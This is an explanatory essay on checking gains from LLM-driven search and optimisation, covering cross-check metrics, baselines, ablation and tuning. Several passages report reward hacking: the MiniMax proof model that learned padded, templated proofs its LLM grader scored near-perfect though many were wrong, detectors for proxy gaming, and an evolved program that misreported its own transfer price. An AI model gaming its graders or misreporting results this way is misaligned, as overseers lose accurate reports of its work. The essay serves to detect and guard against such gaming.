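In the worked example, the control scores are more informative when they disagree with the optimised score than when they agree. Models with the same training data are likely to have highly correlated errors, and even separate datasets may come from the same laboratory tests and cover the same families of molecules. A molecule that scores well on all three models may therefore still be useless. Two models trained on small datasets can also disagree about ordinary molecules, so before interpreting a gap, the user should measure the gap on real molecules with similarly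 high predictions.

Implausibly high scores are another warning sign. *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) compared several optimisers on a standard benchmark score based on how readily a molecule dissolves in oil. All of them produced molecules that scored far above any in the dataset, and the best-scoring molecules looked unrealistic.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, trained a model to predict the brightness of green fluorescent protein from variants close to the natural one. They then let a search optimise the predicted brightness over a wider range of variants, and compared the predictions with existing measurements. The model was adequate near the natural protein, but as the search moved away from the training data, the predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

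### A proof grader that lost touch with the experts

The same thing happened on a larger scale at the Chinese company MiniMax, which trained a language model to write proofs for mathematics competitions. No program can check a proof written in ordinary language, so another language model graded each one, and training reinforced proofs that received high grades. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), a technical report, describes how this failed with M2, an earlier generation of the company's models. A single judge compared each proof with a marking scheme, and the grades rose steadily for several hundred training steps.

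The team then gave 30 proofs with an average grade of 0.99 out of 1 to an independent expert, who found about five of them (17%) correct and ten (a third) plainly wrong. The available figures come from *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026), an AI-generated podcast about the report. With so few proofs, the 95% interval for the correct share runs from 7% to 34%, but even the upper end is far below what the grades implied.

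The podcast describes the expert as human, but this is uncertain because *MaxProof*, MiniMax's own article, refers to an "independent oracle scorer" in a related comparison without specifying whether it was a person. In that comparison, the share of proofs with a high training grade and a low oracle score rose from 2.9% to 8.0% during the run. The audit found a higher share, one-third, mainly because it looked only at proofs with nearly perfect grades.

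The form of the proofs had changed far more than their quality. The average proof grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000. The share that opened with "We are given" rose from about 10% to 90%, and phrases such as "it can be shown" appeared where the difficult steps belonged. A grader that worked reasonably well on early proofs was therefore unreliable on later ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that testing a grader on a fixed set of examples is not enough, because the search will produce examples of a different kind.

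MiniMax now monitors nine signals during training, including length, repeated templates and vague phrases. Most of them aren't cross-check metrics because they don't measure correctness. A longer proof, for example, may be a better one. But they cost almost nothing, and the user can use them to decide when to pay for an expert.

A small expert audit can also help show that a grader is reliable. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model wrote a separate checking program for each theorem, and other models learned to produce counterexamples that the programs accepted. One of the researchers then independently judged 177 of these models' answers, agreeing with 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections, and found no sign that the models were exploiting the checks. An outside examiner would have been more convincing, but the sample is worth imitating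 because it came from real output after training and included rejections. Including rejections meant the audit could detect a grader that was too strict as well as one that was too lenient.

Problems with known answers provide an easier check on a proof grader. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved graders' results on proofs but not their precision on problems with a definite final answer. They concluded that current models often reward style or procedure instead of valid mathematics.

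### Changing the format and the content separately

If a grader may be responding to style, a user can test this directly by changing the style. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, presented at the ACL conference, developed a procedure for answers that a language model scores:

1. Make five versions of an answer with a different format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and record the average drop in score, F.
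2. Make five versions with the same format but different wording or only the key information, and record the average drop, K.
3. Use automatic tests of meaning to reject versions that have changed too much.
4. Calculate F / (F + K), and flag the answer if the ratio is above a threshold.

One summary in their paper received 8.1 out of 10 from the judge and 7.9 from people. Its F was 0.08 and its K was 0.15, so the ratio is 0.35. Another received 8.2 from the judge but only 5.1 from people, with an F of 0.31 and a K of −0.12. Its ratio is 1.63, well above the threshold of about 0.6 that worked best. This is also outside the range of 0 to 1 that the researchers claim, because they did not allow for negative values.

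The second step has a more serious weakness: a small K is not a sign of trouble, because a sound judge should give a faithful paraphrase about the same score as the original. Introducing a real mistake would be a better test, since a sound judge should then lower the score.

The full system combined this test with two other detectors. On 1,200 human-labelled answers, it found 78.6% of the cases of gaming, and 74.2% of its warnings were correct. Gaming occurred in 17.1% of the answers, so the system found about 161 cases, missed 44 and raised 56 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the first two percentages, was 0.763 in one comparison and 0.734 in another. In the second comparison, disagreement among several reward models scored 0.687 and the system without the format test scored 0.694, so the test helps only a little.

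The paper's results for reinforcement learning provide weaker support, because *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for a set of six other detectors, also on 2,156 labelled episodes.

A stress test of this kind examines the original evaluator without measuring the target a second time. It can reveal that a judge rewards headings, but not that the judge is wrong about the mathematics. Akter and colleagues also cross-checked the judge's scores against human preferences. The correlation between the two fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints while they trained models against GPT-4 as the judge.

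### Keeping a cheap evaluator in line with an expensive one

The most trustworthy measure is often too slow to use on every candidate. Liu and colleagues note that a computer can verify AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication method in under a millisecond, while a large network simulation takes 11 to 27 hours and a battery test about four days. Their system, Janus, uses cheap evaluators to decide which candidates deserve the expensive measurement, and keeps correcting them with its results:

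1. A language model proposes new programs, and several cheap evaluators, which are also programs written by the model, rank them.
2. At intervals, the system runs the expensive evaluation on a candidate, chosen for its predicted quality, its novelty and the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. Only valid candidates with an expensive measurement can enter the archive and become parents.
4. The system uses the new results to refit the cheap evaluators, and the model proposes replacements for them. The system keeps those that are best at picking out the top programs measured so far.
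5. An evaluator gains influence over similar candidates when its recommendations turn out well, and loses influence when they don't.

On five engineering tasks, Janus needed 59.1% fewer resource-intensive evaluations on average to reach 99% of the final improvement achieved by an otherwise similar search. The third step matters most for reliability. A candidate that exploits a less intensive evaluator can waste a resource-intensive measurement, but the search can't generate new candidates from it unless it also does well on that measurement.

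Writing the low-compute evaluators as programs can help when data is scarce. In one test, evaluators had to learn from 12 network simulations how many computers can send data at once before the network starts to drop it. On eight new network settings, a formula from a language model missed that number by an average of half a step on the scale of tested values, compared with 2.1 steps for the best conventional statistical model.

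Janus makes the search reflect the expensive measure more accurately, but the search now uses that measure to select candidates. Selection can therefore inflate its scores, and the measure can have flaws of its own. For example, the battery task is named after PyBaMM, a battery simulator, and a high simulated score would still need to be checked on physical cells.

### What happens when the search uses the check

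Adding a good cross-check metric to the score can produce better candidates, but the metric then stops being independent evidence. The same happens to a sanity check used inside the search loop.

In the earlier example, a candidate with a score of 3 is 2.12 standard deviations above the average. If the search instead selects on the average of the score and an independent check, and picks a candidate that is also 2.12 standard deviations above the average on this combined measure, the candidate's expected true quality rises from 1.5 to 1.73. But the expected value of both the score and the check is now 2.60. The check, which was right on average when the search selected on the score alone, is now too high by 0.87 on average. Its agreement with the score is therefore no longer evidence that the score is accurate, and only a third measure could reveal the inflation.

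Chemical validity is one example. A generated structure is valid if it obeys basic rules, such as the number of bonds each atom can form. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) points out that one popular genetic algorithm achieves perfect final validity because it discards invalid molecules during its search. That score doesn't show whether the method has learned any chemistry, so the paper reports its own model's validity with rule checking turned off, which was at least 0.94.

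A user can also make the check part of selection, for instance by stopping the search when the check's score peaks. Doing this once does little harm, but the reported result should then come from another measurement.

When a search uses several measures together, errors in any one of them are less likely to distort the results, provided that the measures make different mistakes. If the score is the average of three judges with independent errors of variance 1, a candidate scoring 3 has an expected true quality of 2.25, compared with 1.5 for the same score from a single judge. If the judges' errors correlate at 0.8, the expected quality is 1.61, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise it above 1.67.

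After the failure with M2, MiniMax adopted a stricter rule. Three judges now grade each proof, two with a marking scheme and one without, and the lowest grade counts. If each judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad proofs and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only 0.1%. If they all make the same mistakes, they will still accept 10%. The rule also rejects more good proofs, since three judges who each independently reject 10% of them will reject 27% overall. Chen and colleagues accept this because rejecting a good proof loses only one candidate, while training on a bad one would reinforce its faults.

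*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a similar rule in which a proof passes only if one model accepts it in all eight checks. Repetition helps catch errors that the model detects only some of the time, but not those it never detects.

MiniMax later trained a faster grader to imitate the three judges' verdicts and used it to select proofs at the olympiad stage. Chen and colleagues present the shared standard as an advantage because it keeps the part that writes proofs consistent with the part that grades them. For cross-checking it is a drawback, because the new grader probably misses the same errors as the judges it imitates. According to the podcast, human experts provided an independent check by reviewing the system's 12 olympiad answers, and they found no wrong proof that it had graded as correct.

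Rotating the measures, so that a different one guides each stage of the search, gives candidates less time to adapt to any one of them. A candidate that exploits one measure is likely to be discarded when the search switches to another. Over a long search, though, the surviving candidates have to do well on every measure in turn, which is much like optimising the average of the measures. At least one measure therefore has to stay out of the rotation.

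### When the second measure may be wrong

A low reading on the check doesn't prove that the gain is false. In the worked example, a candidate with a score of 3 has an expected reading of 1.5 on an independent check, with a standard deviation of 1.22, so any reading between −0.9 and 3.9 is unremarkable. If the winners of 25 independent runs all score 3, the standard deviation of their average reading is only 0.24, which makes a consistent shortfall easy to see.

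A noisy check should also get less weight. Suppose the score is 3 and the check gives 0. The best estimate of true quality is 1.0 if both errors have variance 1, but rises to 1.33 if the check's error has variance 4 instead.

Sometimes the check isn't sensitive enough to detect the improvement. For the kernel study, one could test this by deliberately slowing a kernel down. If the kernel takes up 2% of training time, doubling its running time should make training take 2% longer. If the check doesn't detect that slowdown, its failure to detect a faster kernel isn't evidence that the speedup is fake.

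The timing of a disagreement also helps explain it. If two measures rank candidates differently from the start, before the search has had time to exploit anything, they probably measure different things, and the user has to decide which is closer to the target. If they agree at first and diverge later, the most likely explanation is that the search has begun to exploit the score. But the second measure can also become unreliable at that point, for instance if it is a predictive model applied to molecules unlike any in its training data.

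Somebody then has to examine a sample of the candidates. It should include those on which the measures disagree most and some on which they agree, and the examiner shouldn't know which measure favoured which candidate. Voting can't replace this step. The podcast describes an olympiad proof that one judge repeatedly gave 7 out of 7 and another gave 6. The proof got a 6 because the lowest grade counted, but only a careful reading could establish whether it had a gap or the second judge was too harsh.

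Users should check the second measure for bugs as carefully when it agrees with the score as when it disagrees. A user who looks for bugs only after a disappointing result, and keeps fixing the measure until the gain reappears, is selecting it for agreement with the score. Users are much less likely to do this by accident if they test the second measure on known cases before the search begins and decide in advance how large a shortfall will count against a candidate.

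## Comparing with simple methods at equal cost

A candidate that still performs well on fresh cases, in new settings and on a second measure is probably a real improvement. But the search method may not be the reason for it, because the same language model might have written an equally good program if someone had asked it often enough. To find out, researchers need to compare the method with a baseline, and the comparison is fair only if both have the same model, evaluator, starting program, expert hints and budget.

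Three kinds of baseline are common:

- **Independent sampling** asks the model for many programs with the same prompt and keeps the best one. No program influences another.
- **Random search** picks candidates at random from a defined set of options, such as possible layouts for a neural network, and needs no language model.
- **Greedy refinement** asks the model for edits to the best program so far, and replaces that program whenever an edit scores higher. It is a search loop with an archive of one.

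If an evolutionary search beats independent sampling, building on earlier programs helps. The search must also beat greedy refinement before we can attribute any of the gain to its archive and islands.

### Hints, tuning and budgets

Expert hints in a prompt are easy to overlook when matching conditions. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on packing 26 circles. With its standard prompt, which advises where to put large circles and which software library to use, ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs. With a prompt that did little more than state the problem, it did so in one run of three. Three runs per prompt are too few to be sure of the difference. If the prompts were equally good, four successes in six runs would still be split this unevenly, in one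 direction or the other, 40% of the time.

Giving every method the same hints may not make a comparison fair, because hints can suit one method better than another. Independent sampling reached a total radius of 2.632 with the plain prompt but only 2.626 with ShinkaEvolve's prompt. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes their system tended to make. Running each method with each prompt would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the method.

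Tuning effort should also be similar on both sides. ShinkaEvolve was not competitive at its default settings, so the researchers adjusted some of them before the comparison.

The budget should be measured in whatever resource limits the user, which may be money, time or the number of evaluations. If each evaluation takes a day, a method that needs six times as many candidates is a poor choice, even if generating them costs very little. Money is the natural unit for a search that mixes cheap and expensive models. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) reports that cheap models can make much of the early progress.

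### Weak baselines in earlier research

Large gains have shrunk in other fields when researchers tried a better baseline. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2019 and 2020 showing that random search is a strong baseline for neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks.

The problem is especially well documented for machine-learning programs that solve the differential equations of fluid flow. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers claiming that such a program beat a conventional solver. They checked each paper against two rules:

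1. Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
2. Compare with an efficient conventional method.

Sixty of the 76 papers, or 79%, broke at least one rule. A typical mistake was to time a fast, approximate neural network against a slow, highly accurate conventional solver, which can also run faster if it uses a coarser grid and gives up some accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional method won seven. In the most cited paper, the speed-up fell from about 1,000 times to 7 times, which is still a real gain.

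They also found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable comparisons. Of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 80% mentioned it in the abstract. In a sample of 60 papers on a technique known to be slower than conventional solvers, only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract.

Some later work has adopted stricter comparisons. *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) lists two coarse conventional simulations alongside its neural solvers. But *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026), an October review, re-tested a neural solver whose original study had no conventional baseline. Once the reviewers counted training time, the neural solver never caught up with a conventional one. Even if they timed only the network's own calculation, it would have to solve about 16 million problems to make up for its training time.

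### Simple methods in four domains

Gideoni and colleagues compared purpose-built search systems with two baselines, independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. In the second, the model writes programs in batches, and the prompts for each new batch include a few earlier programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully. The method favours higher-scoring programs only when it picks the final winner.

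| Domain | Budget per problem | Purpose-built system | Independent sampling did at least as well | Conditioned sampling did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 problems | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimisation contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The mathematical problems came from AlphaEvolve's list, and all three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The table counts ties as successes. Conditioned sampling won four problems, tied two and lost three, while independent sampling won two, tied two and lost five. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. The results show no clear advantage for either ShinkaEvolve or the simple methods at this budget.

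Gideoni and colleagues argue that how a person sets up a mathematical problem matters more than the search method. One of the nine problems asks for the lowest possible upper bound. AlphaEvolve had lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched that. The researchers then rewrote the problem to be more numerically stable and allow functions with eight coefficients instead of four. With this version, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

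In the Kaggle competitions, the model's first programs almost never ran without errors. The researchers therefore had to let both baselines debug their programs, which made the baselines less simple. Independent sampling still did worse than AIDE in eight of the ten competitions, so seeing earlier programs probably helps on this kind of task.

The simple methods won most clearly in the optimisation contests. Gideoni and colleagues offer two possible reasons. ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits part of a file when a complete rewrite might work better, and it may commit too early to a poor approach. Either problem could matter less in a search with more than 50 programs.

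The fourth domain was designing scaffolds, programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer a question. Each search tested its scaffolds on 30 questions from a school mathematics competition, asking each question three times. Every automatically designed scaffold scored more than ten percentage points lower on the next year's questions, while a hand-written scaffold that takes a majority vote scored about five points lower. Much of the apparent gain was selection inflation. When the researchers tested the winners ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. Independent sampling found a better scaffold when the leading candidates had to pass a longer test before the final choice.

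### How the number of runs changes the ranking

A comparison based on one run per method can also lead to the wrong choice of method. Suppose four runs of a steady method all score 5, while four runs of an erratic one score 1, 2, 3 and 10. The steady method has the higher average, 5 against 4. But a user who runs either method twice and keeps the better result should expect 5 from the steady method and 6.3 from the erratic one.

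In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues calculated this expected best score for many budgets. They ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks, with forty runs of 200 iterations for each combination of method and task. All used the model GPT-5 mini. For a depth of t iterations, they took the best score that each run had reached by then. If m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ … ≤ mₙ are those scores in order, the expected best of k runs is

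Σⱼ mⱼ × C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that mⱼ is the highest score in a random group of k runs. For the erratic method with k = 2, the formula gives (1×2 + 2×3 + 3×10)/6, or 6.3.

One of the tasks, Cloudcast, is to plan cheap data transfers to many places at once. Here the order of the methods changed with the number of runs:

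| Method | Expected score, one run (thousandths) | Best score, forty runs (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX ranks last with one run and first with forty. The forty-run figure is the highest score from all the runs, so a single program can determine it. In their October paper, Oved and colleagues report that EvoX's top Cloudcast program misreported its own transfer price. After they removed it, at a smaller budget, EvoX and AdaEvolve were level and both were ahead of OpenEvolve. EvoX's first place is therefore doubtful, but its rise past OpenEvolve probably isn't due to the misreported price.

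The ranking also reversed, by a smaller margin, on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that no three of them form a very small triangle. AdaEvolve led by about 3% with one run, and EvoX led by 0.7% with forty runs. The audit found no exploits on this task.

The best way to divide a budget also varied. On PRISM, a task about scheduling language models on servers, a tenth of the full budget was best spent on four long runs with EvoX but on 36 short runs with OpenEvolve. To make such differences visible, Oved and colleagues recommend the following protocol:

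1. Run each method several times and log the score of every candidate.
2. Use the logs to calculate the expected best score for each number of runs and iterations.
3. For each total budget, report the best score and the division of the budget that achieved it.
4. Choose the number of iterations separately for each method and task.

They write that this requires no extra runs, but that is true only for someone who already has the logs. Forty runs of one method on one task used between 108 and 309 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The average was 194 million, so all fifteen combinations of method and task used about 2.9 billion. A smaller study with five runs can use the same formula for up to five runs.

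### Greedy refinement as the baseline

Gupta and colleagues compared greedy refinement with 30 other ways of organising a search, using three mathematical tasks and four open models. They ran greedy refinement 30 or 100 times for each combination of model and task. They then ran each alternative five times and compared its best score with the best of five greedy runs drawn at random. Both sides of each comparison had the same budget, measured in programs generated.

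The strongest alternative works on the best program 80% of the time and on a random earlier one otherwise. In 91% of the random draws, it beat greedy refinement on at least seven of the twelve combinations. If the two methods were equally good, an alternative chosen in advance would do this well about 2% of the time. Correcting for the 30 alternatives tested raises that figure to 68%, so the result is not evidence of an advantage. The complete OpenEvolve-style search did worst, winning on a majority of combinations in only 3% of the draws. Each alternative had only five runs per combination, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage.

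Gupta and colleagues got better average results by spreading the budget. They started twelve searches, dropped the weaker ones at three checkpoints and finished only one. On a budget equal to five complete runs, this approach scored 85.8% on average, compared with 84.4% for five greedy runs.

Greedy refinement can find good solutions as well as serve as a baseline. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) used it with an open 20-billion-parameter model to find a circle packing slightly better than AlphaEvolve's. The search took less than five hours on eight GPUs. Greedy refinement also beat repeated edits of the starting program on this task. On another problem, about sums and differences of sets, the methods they compared performed about equally and fell short of AlphaEvolve. Each method had only three runs.

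### Paying for tokens instead of proposals

Most of these comparisons count proposals, the programs that the model writes. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved and colleagues show that some proposals use far more tokens than others. The prompts in an evolutionary search contain earlier programs and get longer as the search continues. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used about 4,000 to 6,000. With the same number of proposals, evolution therefore used nearly six times as much compute as sampling. On a single task, one evolutionary method could use 1.9 times as many tokens as another.

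The researchers used the logs to calculate how many tokens each run had consumed by the time each program appeared. They gave sampling the same number of tokens and removed exploits from both sides. Evolution then led by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where it led by 23% to 28%. Evolution seems to help there because small edits can keep improving a good arrangement of points.

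Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an accounting artefact, but their figures only partly support this. With exploits excluded, evolution's average lead was already only 9% at equal proposals, and counting tokens reduced it to 7%. Taking six times as many samples made little difference because sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples raised the best score by between 0% and 3.6%, depending on the task.

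A small percentage can also matter. Evolution beat sampling by up to 4% on circle packing, where AlphaEvolve's result and the best published one differ by about 0.005%. A user trying to break the record could not ignore that 4%, though sampling could be enough for someone who wants any good packing.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because model providers usually charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes. Evolutionary prompts are long, so the difference in price per program is probably smaller than the difference in tokens. Reporting the two counts separately would let readers apply current prices.

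### What larger searches and stronger models might change

Defenders of evolutionary search can point out that these studies were small compared with the searches behind the best-known results. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that FunSearch took two million programs and $800 to $1,400 for one instance of a mathematical problem. Two million is 250 times the 8,000 proposals Oved and colleagues allowed for each method and task. Gideoni and colleagues' results also show the limits of a $20 budget. In the kissing number problem, the goal is to find how many equal spheres can touch another of the same size. In eleven dimensions, both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593. Because all three methods fell so far short, their ranking is weak evidence of which could set a record.

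The choice of model matters too. When Oved and colleagues repeated three of their tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average lead at equal tokens was 30%. On Cloudcast its lead was more than 50%, compared with at most 5% with GPT-5 mini. Their comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out, about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary search. Evolution was still improving at that point, so its lead might have grown. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), which also studies how to divide a search budget, did not test the leading commercial models used for AlphaEvolve and FunSearch.

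Some controlled comparisons do favour evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Every method used the same model, evaluator and number of proposals, and was run ten times. The evolutionary searches kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few programs. Because the methods were matched on proposals rather than tokens, prompting alone probably used fewer tokens. But more tokens might not have helped much if it had already stopped improving.

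These results are good reasons not to dismiss evolutionary search, but they don't show that its extra machinery is necessary at large scale. On two tasks, AlphaEvolve's developers compared it with a version that kept editing the same starting program, and that version did worse. This is evidence that building on earlier programs helps, but it doesn't show whether a search also needs an archive and islands. Gideoni and colleagues mention one later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, with a larger budget of hundreds of dollars per experiment, in which a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs. An organisation that can afford a very large search could settle the question for its own problem by giving greedy refinement the same budget.

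A user who needs one good program may not care which method found it. Testing the program then matters more than ranking the methods, and a baseline is mainly a way to save money. The user can start with independent samples, doubling their number until the best score stops rising, and then try greedy refinement. If refinement also stalls and the result still isn't good enough, a more elaborate search may be worth its cost.

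## What produced the gain and whether it is new

Comparing a search with a simpler method run from scratch can show whether the search was worth running, but not which step produced the gain. The winning program may score higher because of a new algorithm, a better value for one constant, or a library the model happened to suggest. To separate these causes, researchers can remove parts of the program, retune its constants, resend the prompt that produced the record result, or run the same search loop with another model.

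*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides records of 121 runs to make such experiments possible. The dataset, EvoTrace, stores each candidate's code, score, parent and prompt, and the accompanying software, EvoReplay, can rerun candidates with the original evaluator. The runs cover four search systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA. In GEPA, the model writes down lessons from earlier attempts. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical problems, such as circle packing, and ten come from AtCoder programming contests. Five language models wrote the candidates. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and together the runs produced 10,672 different programs.

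Few of those programs contributed to a winner. The median chain of edits from the starting program to the final best was six edits long on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. The researchers also had a language model sort every edit into nine types. Changes to constants were the most common, but other types were more likely to help. Compared with other edits, those that replaced a core part of the algorithm had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score, and those that added or removed an external library had 3.58 times the odds. The library figure is uncertain because it comes from only 104 edits, and the library label was the only label that did badly when a person checked the model's sorting.

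### Removing parts

Ablation means removing part of a program and scoring what remains. The drop in score is a first estimate of what the part contributes, but it can mislead when parts overlap. Suppose a packing program has two routines for escaping from bad arrangements. It scores 80 with both, 79 with either one alone and 50 with neither. Removing one routine at a time suggests that each contributes only 1 point, but removing both lowers the score by 30. Testing all four combinations reveals the overlap. Each routine adds 29 points if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its average contribution is 15.

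Deleting part of a program can also leave it with unsuitable constants, since the search chose them for the complete program. In one EvoTrace run, an edit deleted the final phase of a program for the Heilbronn problem, and the score rose by 0.067. But the same edit changed the number of restarts, the length of each one and the starting temperature of the optimiser, so the log alone isn't enough to tell whether the deletion helped. This difficulty is common, since about two-thirds of all edits in EvoTrace had more than one label. The remedy is to make each change separately and retune the constants after a deletion.

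### The tuning gap

Pelleriti and colleagues measured how much of a run's gain tuning could have achieved. They treat a program as a fixed structure s with a list of adjustable constants θ. The best score that tuning can reach with that structure is its tuning ceiling:

ceiling(s) = max over θ of score(s, θ)

The tuning gap is the search's best score minus this ceiling. If it is large and positive, the search found something that tuning this program could not. If it is zero or negative, tuning would have done at least as well.

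To estimate the ceiling, the researchers took 36 intermediate programs from the runs and did the following with each:

1. A language model picked up to eight constants, such as step sizes and cooling rates, and proposed a range for each.
2. Software moved the constants to a block at the top of the program and left the rest of the code alone.
3. An optimiser tried eight random settings, then chose 16 more with the help of a statistical model of the results so far.

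The median program had six adjustable constants. Tuning raised the score of 22 programs, left eight unchanged and lowered six. The six losses are artefacts, because a program's true ceiling can't be lower than its score with the original constants. In those cases, 24 evaluations failed to find settings as good as the originals, so the measured ceilings are probably too low and the tuning gaps too large.

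For 15 of the programs, Pelleriti and colleagues also compared the tuned score with the run's final best score. Tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases, with a median lead of 0.025. In the most extreme case, a run on the Heilbronn problem finished at 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning one of its intermediate programs reached 0.886.

The earlier structural changes may still have mattered, because the intermediate programs already contained them before tuning. Suppose a starting program scores 0.30 and tuning raises it to 0.40. Halfway through the run, the search has a program that scores 0.65, and tuning raises that to 0.80. The run finishes at 0.78. The tuning gap of the halfway program is −0.02, so tuning could have replaced the second half of the run. The gap of the starting program is 0.38. The first half of the search doubled the score that tuning could reach, from 0.40 to 0.80, which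 required changing the structure. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the late iterations of runs on mathematical tasks.

Even that conclusion needs two qualifications. The comparison was between a tuned intermediate program and an untuned final one, and tuning the final program might have restored its lead. The adjustable constants also included the number of iterations and restarts, which the optimiser could raise by factors of five and ten, so some of the gain may come from running the program for longer, within whatever time limit the evaluator set. A stricter test would tune both programs and hold their running time constant.

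Tuning should also be mechanical, since a language model may change more than the constants. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) describes a search for ways to spread 600 points over a sphere in 11 dimensions. The researchers gave the evolved program to Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for minimal changes, such as different constants or function arguments, but the model also rewrote the formulas that guided the optimisation and the step that moves points out of bad arrangements. Any gain from such an edit combines the effects of tuning and new structure.

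### Lines that come back

In the median EvoTrace run, about 30% of the lines added by edits had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. These lines typically returned after five iterations. In one run, the search changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

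The edit just before a record may therefore have restored an old idea, and counting added lines exaggerates how much new material a search produces. This doesn't mean that 30% of the budget was wasted, because undoing a bad change is a normal part of trial and error. The definition is also unclear, because the main text counts only exact copies, while an appendix says that the same figure includes lines that differ only in their numbers and changes to comments or spacing.

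### Replaying the prompt

Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether a record was a nearly inevitable answer to its prompt or a lucky one. They took 36 records and sent each saved prompt to a model ten more times. The new programs almost always ran without errors, but they almost never matched the original and their median score was 0.76 times the original's. Some decline is expected, because the search had kept the original for its unusually high score.

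The researchers conclude that the gain is "broadly reproducible" from the same prompt, but the 0.76 figure doesn't establish that. The prompt usually contains the parent program, which may already have scored nearly as much as the record. If the parent scored 90 and the record 100, a replay that scores 76 has recovered 76% of the score and none of the gain. A better measure is

share of gain recovered = (replay − parent) / (record − parent)

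together with the fraction of replays that beat the parent. Results also varied widely between prompts. Replays of one circle-packing record came very close to the original score, while for another circle-packing prompt half of the replays failed in the evaluator. Two of the four examples in the paper carry the labels "neutral" and "regress", which suggests that some of the 36 events weren't improvements at all.

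### Substituting the model

The last experiment keeps the search loop fixed and changes the language model. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models on eight tasks, including route planning and packing items into bins. Every model had the same initial programs or solutions, evaluator, selection rule and budget of 300 proposals. Each model ran twice on each task.

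The researchers measured each model's ability without the search by taking its best answer from 12 direct attempts. Models that did well on this test generally finished higher, but some with nearly equal direct scores had very different final results. The share of steps that set a new best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the direct scores did. This is partly true by construction, since runs that improve more often tend to finish higher. More surprisingly, models whose proposals differed most from earlier ones did no better than the rest. The tested models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, so their ranking is only of historical interest.

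Scoring a model's direct attempts, made without feedback, separates what the model could already do from what the feedback added. If a dozen direct attempts reach 95% of the winner's score, most of that score is due to the model.

### Gains that came from the public tests

Ten of the EvoTrace tasks have a second, private set of test cases that was kept out of the search. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 pairs of run and problem on these private tests. They define overfitting as a rise in the public score with a fall in the private one, and report that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems scored. But their table lists overfitting on 3 of 8 problems for EvoX, 1 of 7 for GEPA, 3 of 9 for OpenEvolve and 2 of 6 for ShinkaEvolve, which would put three systems above 30%.

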